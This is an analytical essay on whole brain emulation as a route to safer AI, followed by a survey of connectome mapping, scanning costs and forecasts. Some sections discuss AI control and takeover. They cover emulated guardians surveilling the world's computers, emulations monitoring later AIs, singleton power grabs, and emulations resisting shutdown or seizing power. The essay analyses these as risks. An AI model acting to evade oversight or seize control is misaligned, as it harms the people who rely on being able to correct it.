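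### An emulated guardian

Turchin proposes a direct way to make it compulsory. He adapts AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", an AI that would watch over the world and hold back more dangerous ones. Goertzel wanted it to be as much smarter than people as people are than chimpanzees. Turchin objects that nobody knows how to control even a mild superintelligence, and would give the job to an emulated person instead. The guardian's software would run on most of the world's computers, forming a surveillance system that could find terrorists and the builders of dangerous AI before they acted.

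Turchin thinks AI is hard to align with human wishes because a weaker agent has to control a much stronger one whose values take a different form. An emulated person would avoid much of this difficulty because they would already have human values and understand what an instruction means in context. People also know how other people usually go wrong. Even if every biological human died, Turchin would count a surviving emulation as a continuation of humanity.

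The guardian would need years of training in science, moral philosophy and AI safety, and would have to accept being copied and restarted. Doctors would then end the person's biological life so that technicians could scan the brain. Turchin compares the volunteer to an astronaut and lists the rewards as immortality, some form of global power and eternal fame. Those rewards could attract the wrong candidates. Turchin knows of nobody suitable and warns that anyone who seems ideal might be a psychopath. Choosing the candidate who scores highest on character tests may select the person who is best at faking good character.

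Turchin lists many other problems. People abuse power, plot treason and dislike being switched off. An emulation with no body and no friends might become mentally ill, or feel like a prisoner or a slave. Some people are obsessive, and a lack of resources usually limits the damage they do, but a world guardian would not have that limit. Slight copying errors could also give the emulation values that are almost human but lead to a dystopia.

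Turchin replies that humans don't behave badly by default and that testing would reveal many faults. A council of different minds could replace the single guardian. Narrow AI programs would record the emulation's thoughts, dampen strong emotions, reward useful work and look for signs of mental illness. Turchin lists the objection that this would enslave a human being but doesn't answer it.

Whoever uses the programs around the guardian to set its rewards and emotions has a great deal of control over it, and so over the world. The public would then have to trust whoever does this as well as the guardian. Damping someone's emotions also changes the person, so their earlier good character is a less reliable guide to what they will do.

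By the 2026 hardware memo's figures, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations, or about one for every 1.6 million people. So AI would have to do nearly all the watching, and the emulations would only decide how to respond to its reports. A committee of living people could do that too, though more slowly. Turchin thinks an intelligence agency equipped with narrow AI is a more realistic guardian in the near term, though a less moral one.

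Turchin concludes that the route through emulation is safer "if we have a lot of time", and that the main question is how to gain that time. The guardian was supposed to provide it by holding back dangerous AI, so something else would have to hold back that AI until the guardian was ready.

### Emulated safety researchers

In their 2011 talk, Salamon and Shulman treated emulation as a stage on the way to AGI. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. A world with emulations therefore ends up with AGI unless something permanently stops the research. The important question is whether developing emulation first would make that AGI more likely to be safe, and Salamon thought it probably would.

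Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* sets out three mechanisms. The first is preparation. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose its candidates carefully and, before any emulations existed, design institutions that would give each one good reasons to behave as the others need it to. Nobody can prepare this way for an AI whose motives are still unknown.

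The second is monitoring, since many copies of fast emulations could watch later, less human AIs more closely than ordinary people could. In the talk, Salamon illustrated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, as computers improve. If emulations sped up along with computers, computers would no longer seem to them to be getting faster, so the joke law would stop applying to them.

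The third mechanism concerns how people build AI. A team with plenty of computing power but little time to think will tend to use brute force. It has more reason to develop a deep theory of what it is building if it has thousands of years to think and comparatively slow computers. Salamon expected emulated researchers to have far more time to think per unit of computing power, so their AI designs should rest more on understanding.

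The memo's hardware figures undermine the last two mechanisms. An emulation running on 20,000 chips at five times human speed uses 4,000 chip-years for each year of thought. That much computing could run one copy of a leading AI model for 250 to 500 years. Thinking would then be scarce relative to brute force, the opposite of what Salamon assumed. A few dozen emulations at that speed also couldn't read everything that thousands of AI copies write. The case for preparation still holds, because it doesn't depend on how fast or numerous the emulations are.

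Salamon also hoped that emulations would take a longer view than we do. They might live indefinitely, and they would already have seen one radical technology arrive, so they might take warnings about the next one more seriously. That is plausible, but coming through one such change unharmed might equally make them overconfident.

According to the abstract, the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. This was an informal poll at a Singularity Summit, taken long before today's AI models, so it mainly shows what one small community believed then.

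### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that getting emulation first would mean going through two dangerous transitions, because AI would still arrive later. If AI came first, there would be little further need for emulation, except to preserve particular people. Mature AI should be the more powerful technology because, unlike an emulation, it does not have to work as a brain does.

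Let e be the probability that the arrival of emulations causes an irreversible disaster. Let a be the probability that AI causes one later, given that the world has come through the first transition safely. Only the worlds that survive the first transition, a share of 1 − e, face the second, so

total risk = e + (1 − e)a.

For example, if e is 0.1 and a is 0.3, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37. Getting emulation first would then be safer only if going straight to AI carried a risk above 37%.

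Let A be the risk of going straight to AI. For emulation first to be as safe, it must reduce the risk from AI by a fraction of at least

[e/(1 − e)] ÷ [A/(1 − A)].

The table gives the reduction needed to break even, which is the odds of disaster from emulation divided by the odds of disaster from going straight to AI.

| Risk of going straight to AI (A) | If e is 5% | If e is 10% | If e is 20% |
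|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 100% | Impossible |
| 20% | 21% | 44% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill us should accept emulation even if it helps only slightly, but someone who puts the risk at 10% should want the emulation transition to be very safe and to bring a large benefit. Bostrom similarly concludes, without numbers, that the emulation-first path is attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI. Those people should also allow for the possibility that civilisation will have improved by the time AI arrives.

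Bostrom gives two reasons why a might be lower than A. First, emulations would narrow the gap in ability between AI and the minds trying to control it, though Bostrom gives this little weight because the gap could still be wide. Second, emulation would extend the front-runner's lead. With a six-month head start and a speed-up of 100,000, patient and cooperative emulations could work on the control problem (how to keep a superintelligent AI doing what its makers intend) for 50,000 years before other emulations competed with them. With the memo's fivefold speed-up, they would have two and a half years.

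Bostrom adds that the front-runner could use its six-month lead to form a singleton, which would give its researchers unlimited time. Speed would then matter much less, because no rival could force them to hurry.

Bostrom expects emulation, on balance, to lower the risk of the later AI transition, but finds it "very unclear" whether this makes up for the risk of the emulation transition. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that the emulation transition may be less risky if scientists scan brains before they fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They describe this as a weaker prediction that depends on the scenario.

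The formula also makes the two risks look more separate than they are. Emulations that are fast, numerous and loyal enough to shut down every dangerous AI project could also seize power for themselves or their owners, so a low value of a may come with a high value of e. Slow and expensive emulations would keep e low but do little about the danger from AI. Supporters of emulation need a middle case, in which emulations are strong enough to help but too weak, or too well governed, to take over.

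### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that making de novo AI safe requires both working out how to give an AI any chosen values and specifying human values in a form it can use. An accurate emulation would require neither. Eth still accepts that AI will eventually be more powerful than emulation, and that the later transition to AI will be more dangerous than the transition to emulation.

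Eth expects the first transition to be fairly safe. Brains tolerate small errors, so minor mistakes in an emulation might do little harm, and psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies. Like Turchin, Eth expects an emulation to improve itself only slowly. Eth also thinks one more human-level mind would be unlikely to conquer the world, since none of the seven billion people alive at the time of writing had done so. People would probably have time to stop an emulation that turned out to be dangerous.

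If an emulation is no more likely to take over than any other person, it is also unlikely to stop everybody else's AI projects. Eth's argument therefore supports using emulations as researchers much more strongly than using them to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

For the second transition, Eth wants the most intelligent and ethical people available to build AI. Eth expects more people to favour emulating someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially while the technology is new and the public is arguing about whom to choose. A group from many cultures might come close to what Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. Eth argues that if such a team couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

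Eth also suggests that emulations could teach an AI human values by giving it much more feedback than ordinary people can. Another possibility is to connect an AI to an emulated human nervous system, which would supply the wishes for the AI to carry out. Connecting an AI to a living brain would be very difficult surgically, and the brain's slowness would hold the AI back.

These benefits depend heavily on how fast emulations run, and Eth relies on Hanson's estimate that they might generally run about 1,000 times faster than people. At five times human speed and $8,000 an hour, an emulation would be a very expensive source of feedback. The memo adds that language models already contain a rich model of human values, learned from human writing, and that researchers can interview and study living people without killing them.

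Comparing emulations with biological humans has also become less useful. In Eth's scenario, emulation is the first form of AGI, so the comparison is with people working on AI safety with ordinary tools. If capable AI systems exist before emulation does, emulations would have to improve on people who already have help from those systems.

Eth points out that if businesses choose whom to copy, they will choose for profit, and this pressure would presumably be much stronger than any public preference for ethical emulations. Hanson expects the resulting workers to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help with AI safety. But the economy he describes is also far more competitive than ours, and firms in a close race to build AI might treat safeguards as optional.

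### Would the copy be trustworthy?

Supporters hope that any emulation good enough to work will also have the original person's motives. Bostrom doubts this, because capturing how someone evaluates things might take a very accurate copy. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the same part of his book, suggests that copying motives might need greater accuracy than copying the ability to do economically useful work, in which case an emulation could be skilled without wanting what the original person wanted.

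*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that errors in the functional model's rules for learning seem to matter much more than errors in its rules for how neurons respond to signals. The response rules seem robust, since patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This supports Eth's claim that brains tolerate errors. But the author expects an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with a different personality and less stable emotions. Larger errors could push it into states that no living brain can enter, and the author thinks it quite possible that the result would be "effectively drunk or insane".

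A group could test for such faults, but if the emulation ran at fivefold speed, the group would need almost five months to find a fault that appeared only after two years of the emulation's own time. That would use up most of Bostrom's six-month lead, and the group would have to test again if it then corrected the rules.

Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy. Bostrom notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that it is hard to predict what a virtuous person will do in a strange new existence, with enhanced intelligence and a chance to rule the world. The usual proposals are to choose the person carefully, test many copies and divide power among people who can check one another. Dividing power seems the most promising, because it doesn't depend on judging any one person correctly. But it weakens the copies' unity, which was one reason to expect them to gain a strategic advantage.

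The memo even questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and by the time emulation is possible they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. Turchin argued the reverse, that we know the human brain much better than any AI, because no comparable AI existed. His argument is much weaker now that researchers can study language models.

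Still, the memo's point about visibility is less decisive than it looks. Engineers could also read the state of every neuron in an emulation, and in both cases the hard part is understanding what the numbers mean. People also have thousands of years of experience judging one another's character, but only that of people who had bodies, would eventually die and could not be copied. That experience is a better guide to an emulated researcher doing familiar work than to an emulated world ruler.

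Cost strengthens the memo's case. If a task needs human motives, a living person with AI tools can usually do it for far less money than an emulation, and without having to die for a brain scan. An emulation is worth having only if the task also needs greater speed, multiple copies or the ability to reset someone's memory. The memo's author thinks the case for emulations is strongest under a global moratorium on further AI development, which would give them time to mature. The author guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1%. Under a moratorium, governments would have stopped dangerous AI without emulations, which would only contribute research during the pause.

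### Tyranny and competition

A group that used emulations to stop all dangerous AI projects would need to know what every large computer was doing for as long as the danger lasted. The same surveillance would let it find its political opponents. The group would also decide when the danger was over, and so when to give up its power. Past tyrants have grown old and died, but a regime that could keep restarting emulations of the same loyal people would never have to face a succession.

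A constitution might require the guardians to share power, or to step down once a safe AI existed. Other groups would have to keep enough independent power from the start to enforce it against them. A treaty between several states with emulations could keep power divided in this way, but it would be slower to establish and easier to break than the rule of one group.

How to count tyranny in the formula depends on how bad it would be. A harsh regime that lasted forever might be almost as great a loss as extinction. Someone who thinks so, and who gives such a regime a 15% chance and other disasters from emulation a 5% chance, should set e at 20%. If going straight to AI carried a 50% risk, developing emulation first would then have to cut that risk by 25% to be worth it, compared with 5% if tyranny were left out.

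Leaving many groups to compete is also dangerous. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two ways in which competition among emulations could destroy what people value, even if no AI ever attacked them. In the first, emulations learn to connect parts of different minds. An emulation can then pay specialised modules to handle its arithmetic, its language or even decisions about its own life, because they do these things better. Emulations that keep doing everything for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals, and eventually there may be a rich and complex economy with no conscious being left to enjoy it. In the second, minds stay conscious but spend all their time on dull work, because friendship, art and play no longer help anyone to compete.

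Both scenarios begin with the unlimited copying that drives wages down, and no welfare programme could guarantee everyone an income while that copying continued. Bostrom argues that if competition does favour such outcomes, only a singleton could prevent them, by controlling which kinds of mind succeed. Creating a singleton could therefore bring back the danger of tyranny.

Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, and allows that the most efficient arrangement might be minds much like ours. At the memo's prices, emulations couldn't compete with ordinary workers, so this kind of erosion couldn't happen until emulations became far cheaper. It would also require a long interval between the two transitions, since otherwise AI would replace emulations as workers before competition had changed them much. Safety researchers would also want a long interval, because it would give them more time to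 work on AI.

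## How close is human brain emulation?

Nobody has yet emulated a whole animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. Scientists have become much better at mapping how neurons connect, and in 2026 they published complete maps of the fruit fly's central nervous system. They are still poor at measuring what each neuron does with the signals it receives, and worse at measuring how its connections change as the animal learns.

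The table shows progress towards brain emulation in five species. The fly's row includes the 2026 maps, and the other rows follow Zanichelli and colleagues' description from late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten maps | About half | 136 neurons in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80%, once a second | Single circuits |
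| Fruit fly | 166,691 with nerve cord | All | Most of the brain, but not cell by cell | Whole brain, very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%) | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (less than a millionth) | About 100 | Whole brain, guessed wiring |

### Recording living brains

Engineers need recordings of brain activity to set a model's values, such as how readily each neuron fires, and to check that the model behaves as the brain did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of activity researchers can record at once, measured by the number of neurons and how often the equipment samples them, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But nobody has captured every signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal.

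The usual way to record large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can film more than 70,000 of their neurons about once a second. But some of those neurons fire 40 or 50 times a second, and the film blurs the signals together. Newer proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough to show single signals. One team used them to film a quarter to a third of a larva's brain 200 times a second, though it has presented data from only one fish.

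Mammal brains scatter light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. In people, researchers can't yet use genetic methods like these and have to insert electrodes instead. During brain surgery, a single probe has recorded about 100 human neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete neuron-by-neuron recordings of a human brain to stay "permanently out of reach".

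If they are right, engineers will have to work out what most human neurons do from the structure of a dead brain. A scan could at least supply rough connection strengths, since experiments on slices of mouse cortex found that larger synapses are reliably stronger. But a wiring map doesn't capture all the signalling between neurons. When one team used light to activate worm neurons individually and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted. Neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and affect cells they don't touch.

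### Mapping the wiring

Even the fastest electron microscopes, which scan a slice with 91 beams at once, are slow. Twenty of them running day and night would take about four years to image one mouse brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures.

Software then has to follow each neuron through the images. With layers 20 nanometres apart, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them, so even a very low error rate can ruin the result. The software may split one neuron into two or merge two into one, so people have to proofread its work to find and fix these mistakes. Proofreading a single large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours.

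Automated tracing has improved quickly. In 2025, Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, which assembles many candidate neurons from traced fragments and uses a second AI model to judge which ones have plausible shapes. On high-quality images, it let a project proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

Expansion microscopy uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Light microscopes normally can't distinguish details closer than about 250 nanometres, so technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, a light microscope can distinguish details that were originally about 20 nanometres apart. One team used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would take more than 300 years to image a mouse brain, but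 these microscopes are fairly cheap and faster ones exist. Researchers can also label particular molecules to see whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and to find the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes usually miss.

Protein barcodes make it easier to trace neurons. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into neurons. Each neuron makes its own combination of the proteins, which technicians stain to make them visible under a microscope. If each protein is present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the slice between them is missing. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

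Protein barcodes would be harder to use on a person. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so the volunteer would need a gene treatment that reached almost every neuron before the scan. One of the viruses that can enter the brain from the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

### What would a scan cost?

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, and could take up to 17 years. Schons thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER have now opened a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. That would cut the cost per neuron from $100–300 to about $1.40.

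Nearly all of the saving comes from proofreading. Schons writes that PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If each of those hours also needs a human proofreader paid $10, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues use, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 6.7 million hours and cost $67 million. The new estimate is therefore possible, but only $33 million of it would be left for everything else, far less than the 2023 budget for imaging alone. Nobody has yet combined the three methods on a large volume. PATHFINDER got its best result on electron microscope images, and the barcode test covered about one part in 45,000 of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious and expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and about $1 billion.

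The cost of scanning a human brain is not well established, but it can be roughly estimated in two ways. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain, so if costs rose in proportion, Schons's $100 million would become about $270 billion. Alternatively, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, these would cost $15–300 billion to buy, and about as much again to maintain every three to five years.

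Both figures assume today's methods, but anyone who scanned a human brain would probably have mapped several mouse brains first and found cheaper ways to do it. Zanichelli and colleagues think better automation alone could make electron microscopes ten times faster, perhaps more. Storing the raw images would take 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), according to the report's website, but researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would shrink the images to about 10 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

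One good scan of one suitable person might be enough for a strategic advantage, since the emulation could then be copied. A large government could afford the scan even at the higher prices. But a site with thousands of microscopes would be about the size of a semiconductor factory, so rivals would probably notice it.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. Their map combined images from several animals. If wiring were enough to emulate the worm, someone would probably have done it long ago, because an ordinary home computer can run a model of that size.

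OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but its nervous system sent signals to the body without receiving any back. BAAIWorm followed in 2024 and added this feedback. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail, and its virtual worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its makers could check their models of single neurons against electrical recordings for only five cells. They inferred the rest from similar neurons, then adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Many different synapse settings can produce similar activity, so this match doesn't show that they found the right ones.

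The models also leave out neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can change a worm's behaviour for seconds or hours. Researchers have identified 461 pairings between these chemicals and the receptors that detect them.

Another approach is to train a neural network on recordings without modelling the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained one on data from 284 worms, and it could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. By their scaling estimate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

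The worm's history is less discouraging than it looks. Until 2005, nobody could switch worm neurons on with light, and recording from many of them in a moving animal is still difficult because the body bends. Many of the worm's neurons also use graded voltages instead of the sharp pulses found in other animals, so some of the problems may be peculiar to worms. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron and measuring the effect on the others. They expected the experiments to take thousands of hours, which is a lot for one laboratory but manageable for a well-funded institute.

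### The fly in a simulated body

A wiring map has been more useful in the fruit fly. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium completed a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model by giving every neuron the same rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, the total decays over time, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about which neurons matter for feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about function, at least for simple reflexes.

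In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company said the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* uses Eon's own blog post to explain how the demonstration worked. Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. It ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds and read the activity of a few neurons, hand-picked by Eon's staff, that carry commands from the brain to the body. The program translated their activity into an instruction such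 as "walk forward" or "groom", and a controller already able to perform that action moved the legs. The movement changed what the fly sensed, and the cycle began again.

The brain's wiring came from a real fly, but engineers supplied the simplified neurons, the links to the body and the ability to walk. Eon's model had no nerve cord, which in a real fly turns the brain's commands into leg movements. Preserving Hope points out that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed when near sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

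Eon's blog post was more careful than its announcement. It described the visual activity shown in the video as "somewhat decorative" and warned against treating the work as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, a private adviser to the company, had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg has answered that uploading comes in different levels. But by that standard, as Preserving Hope observes, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024. (Philip Shiu is also a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation Report and owns shares in Eon.)

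*The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, tested the same objection. The researchers connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body, and trained a second network to translate between the two. The fly learned to walk, although worms have no legs. Reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted better controls, such as replacing the worm's wiring with random connections. One also noted that worm circuits naturally produce rhythms, which might have helped with walking. Even so, the result shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation when a trained controller could have produced it. Shiu's predictions about individual neurons are much better evidence, because a script that only looked right would have failed them.

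Two newer maps fill the largest gap in Eon's model. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps all 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes it as the first map to join the two through an intact neck. A team led from Harvard and Princeton also mapped a fly's brain and nerve cord, which AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) also calls a first. Modellers can now follow a command from the brain into the circuits that control the legs, but not all the way to the muscles. Andregg told Mindplex that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

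### Mouse and human brains

The best mouse data come from MICrONS, a US government-funded project that mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before the scan, the team recorded about 75,000 neurons in and around this area while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare many of the cells' activity with their connections. By January 2025, people had proofread the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain.

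Rodent models cover even less. The Allen Institute built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. It had no map of the connections, so it placed them where the branches of neighbouring neurons came close together, then removed most of them to match measured densities. Critics replied that the resulting cortex is realistic only on average. Such a model may be useful for studying disease, but it would not contain any particular animal's memories.

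The same objection applies to the largest human simulation, Lu and colleagues' 86-billion-neuron model. They estimated its wiring from scans of a living person's brain that lump huge numbers of neurons together. The simulated cortex's activity correlated well with the person's brain scans (0.75), but those scans are just as coarse, so the match is little evidence that the model gets individual cells right, and it doesn't bring anyone closer to copying a person.

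The largest detailed map of human tissue covers a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the first release included 104 proofread neurons.

### The missing rules of learning

Even a perfect map of a human brain would leave out how the brain changes. In Shiu's fly model, as in most others, every connection keeps the same strength while the program runs. A real male fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts less afterwards. The model can't learn like this, and an emulation with the same limitation would be little use for long research, as explained earlier.

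Neuroscientists do have candidate rules. One well-known rule depends on timing. Suppose neuron A sends signals to neuron B, and let Δt be the time from A's firing to B's. The change in the strength of the connection, Δw, is then

Δw = A₊ × exp(−Δt/τ₊) if A fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋ × exp(Δt/τ₋) if B fires first (Δt < 0).

The connection strengthens if A fires just before B, and so may have helped cause B to fire, and weakens if B fires just before A. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, while τ₊ and τ₋, typically tens of milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between firings grows.

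In real synapses, the change also depends on how fast the neurons fire, whether they fire in bursts, and how much calcium enters the cell. Chemicals such as dopamine can alter it too, and over days the brain grows new connections and removes old ones. Even the simple rule has four values, which could differ for each kind of connection. A brain with 1,000 types of neuron could have up to a million kinds of connection and so four million values to measure, although most pairs of types never connect.

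To measure the rule for one kind of connection, a researcher has to find two connected neurons in living tissue and put an electrode on each. The researcher measures the connection's strength, makes the cells fire in a chosen pattern, and tracks the strength for hours afterward, then repeats the experiment with other timings, firing rates and chemicals. Such recordings are difficult and usually short, but the changes that matter for memory can take hours or days.

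A scan can't replace these experiments because it destroys the brain and captures a single moment. It may show that a synapse is large, and therefore probably strong, but not what made it grow or what would make it shrink. Researchers can't scan the same brain before and after it learns something. They could compare trained animals with untrained ones, but individuals differ even without training. In worms of the same age, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can vary from one animal to the next. A team would need to map many animals to isolate the effect of learning, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping 100 worms just to measure normal variation.

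The most promising way around this is to record a small animal's brain while it learns, then scan the same brain for physical signs of the changes. If certain receptors or synapse shapes reliably accompany certain learning rules, engineers could infer the rules from a scan of a human brain. They could check some of the results on living human tissue left over from surgery, though only for the brain regions that surgeons remove. The task would be much easier if a few rules covered most synapses.

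Current tests of brain models can't show whether anyone has succeeded. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, gives a model 10 seconds of a zebrafish larva's brain activity and scores how well it predicts the next 30. A model with fixed connections could do well at this, so the test doesn't show whether an emulation can learn. A better test of learning would train real and emulated flies the same way and compare what they remembered the next day. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for the field to agree on definitions and measures of success. Those measures should include learning if emulations are meant to do research.

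### A small field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Much of the money comes from programmes with other aims. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping brain connections, divided among 11 projects. The lowest estimate above for the microscopes needed to scan a human brain, $15 billion, is 100 times as much. The funding is also unreliable. A $33 million project led by Harvard, which aimed to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, seems to have been affected by changes to the agency's priorities in early 2025, though the work apparently continued without its support.

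Few academic laboratories can build a complete system for recording, scanning and modelling, and scientists rarely earn promotion by collecting thousands of hours of standard measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend start-up companies and focused research organisations, which are non-profit groups, such as E11 Bio, set up to finish one large technical project. The worm would be the cheapest animal for finding out what an emulation needs, but when they wrote, nobody had set up such an organisation for it.

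In a field this small, a few large donors or one interested government could change the pace considerably. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a successful mouse emulation would bring massive investment in human emulation. If so, funding may stay low for years and then rise suddenly. But a publicly announced mouse emulation would alert every government at once, so a group that wanted a large lead over its rivals would have to invest before then, while the evidence that emulation works was still weak.

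## Could emulation arrive before dangerous AI?

Emulation will probably arrive after dangerous AI unless AI progress slows sharply or governments halt it. The most optimistic recent estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. Some prominent forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts by 2030, while others expect very capable AI around 2040 or 2050. Emulation could arrive first only if AI comes towards the late end of that range.

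### When might human emulation be possible?

Some early forecasts were far too confident. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. The Blue Brain Project, which he founded, has since modelled only part of a rat's cortex.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) runs the same forecast many times with different random assumptions about computing needs, funding, scanning and neuroscience. Assuming emulation is feasible at all, the median arrival date was 2064. A fairly simple brain model was more likely to be enough in the runs where emulation came early, while computing power was more likely to be the obstacle in the runs where it came late.

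Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation Report, gave newer estimates in an essay for Asimov Press. An accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, might take three to eight years. If that works, Schons would expect a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic and adds that the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

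Those dates are for a generic brain, because researchers would have to combine data from many individuals. The plan for strategic advantage requires a copy of one person whose skills and loyalties the group already knows, and Schons considers copying a specific person a further and more speculative step. Even the mouse date looks ambitious, since the McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain.

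Neuroscientists in general expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them in late 2024, asking when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human so closely that the emulation's behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
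|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human brain emulation are rough. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, and they had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. They also answered before Google introduced PATHFINDER, which made proofreading much faster. But they don't expect even a worm emulation until about 2045, although biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986.

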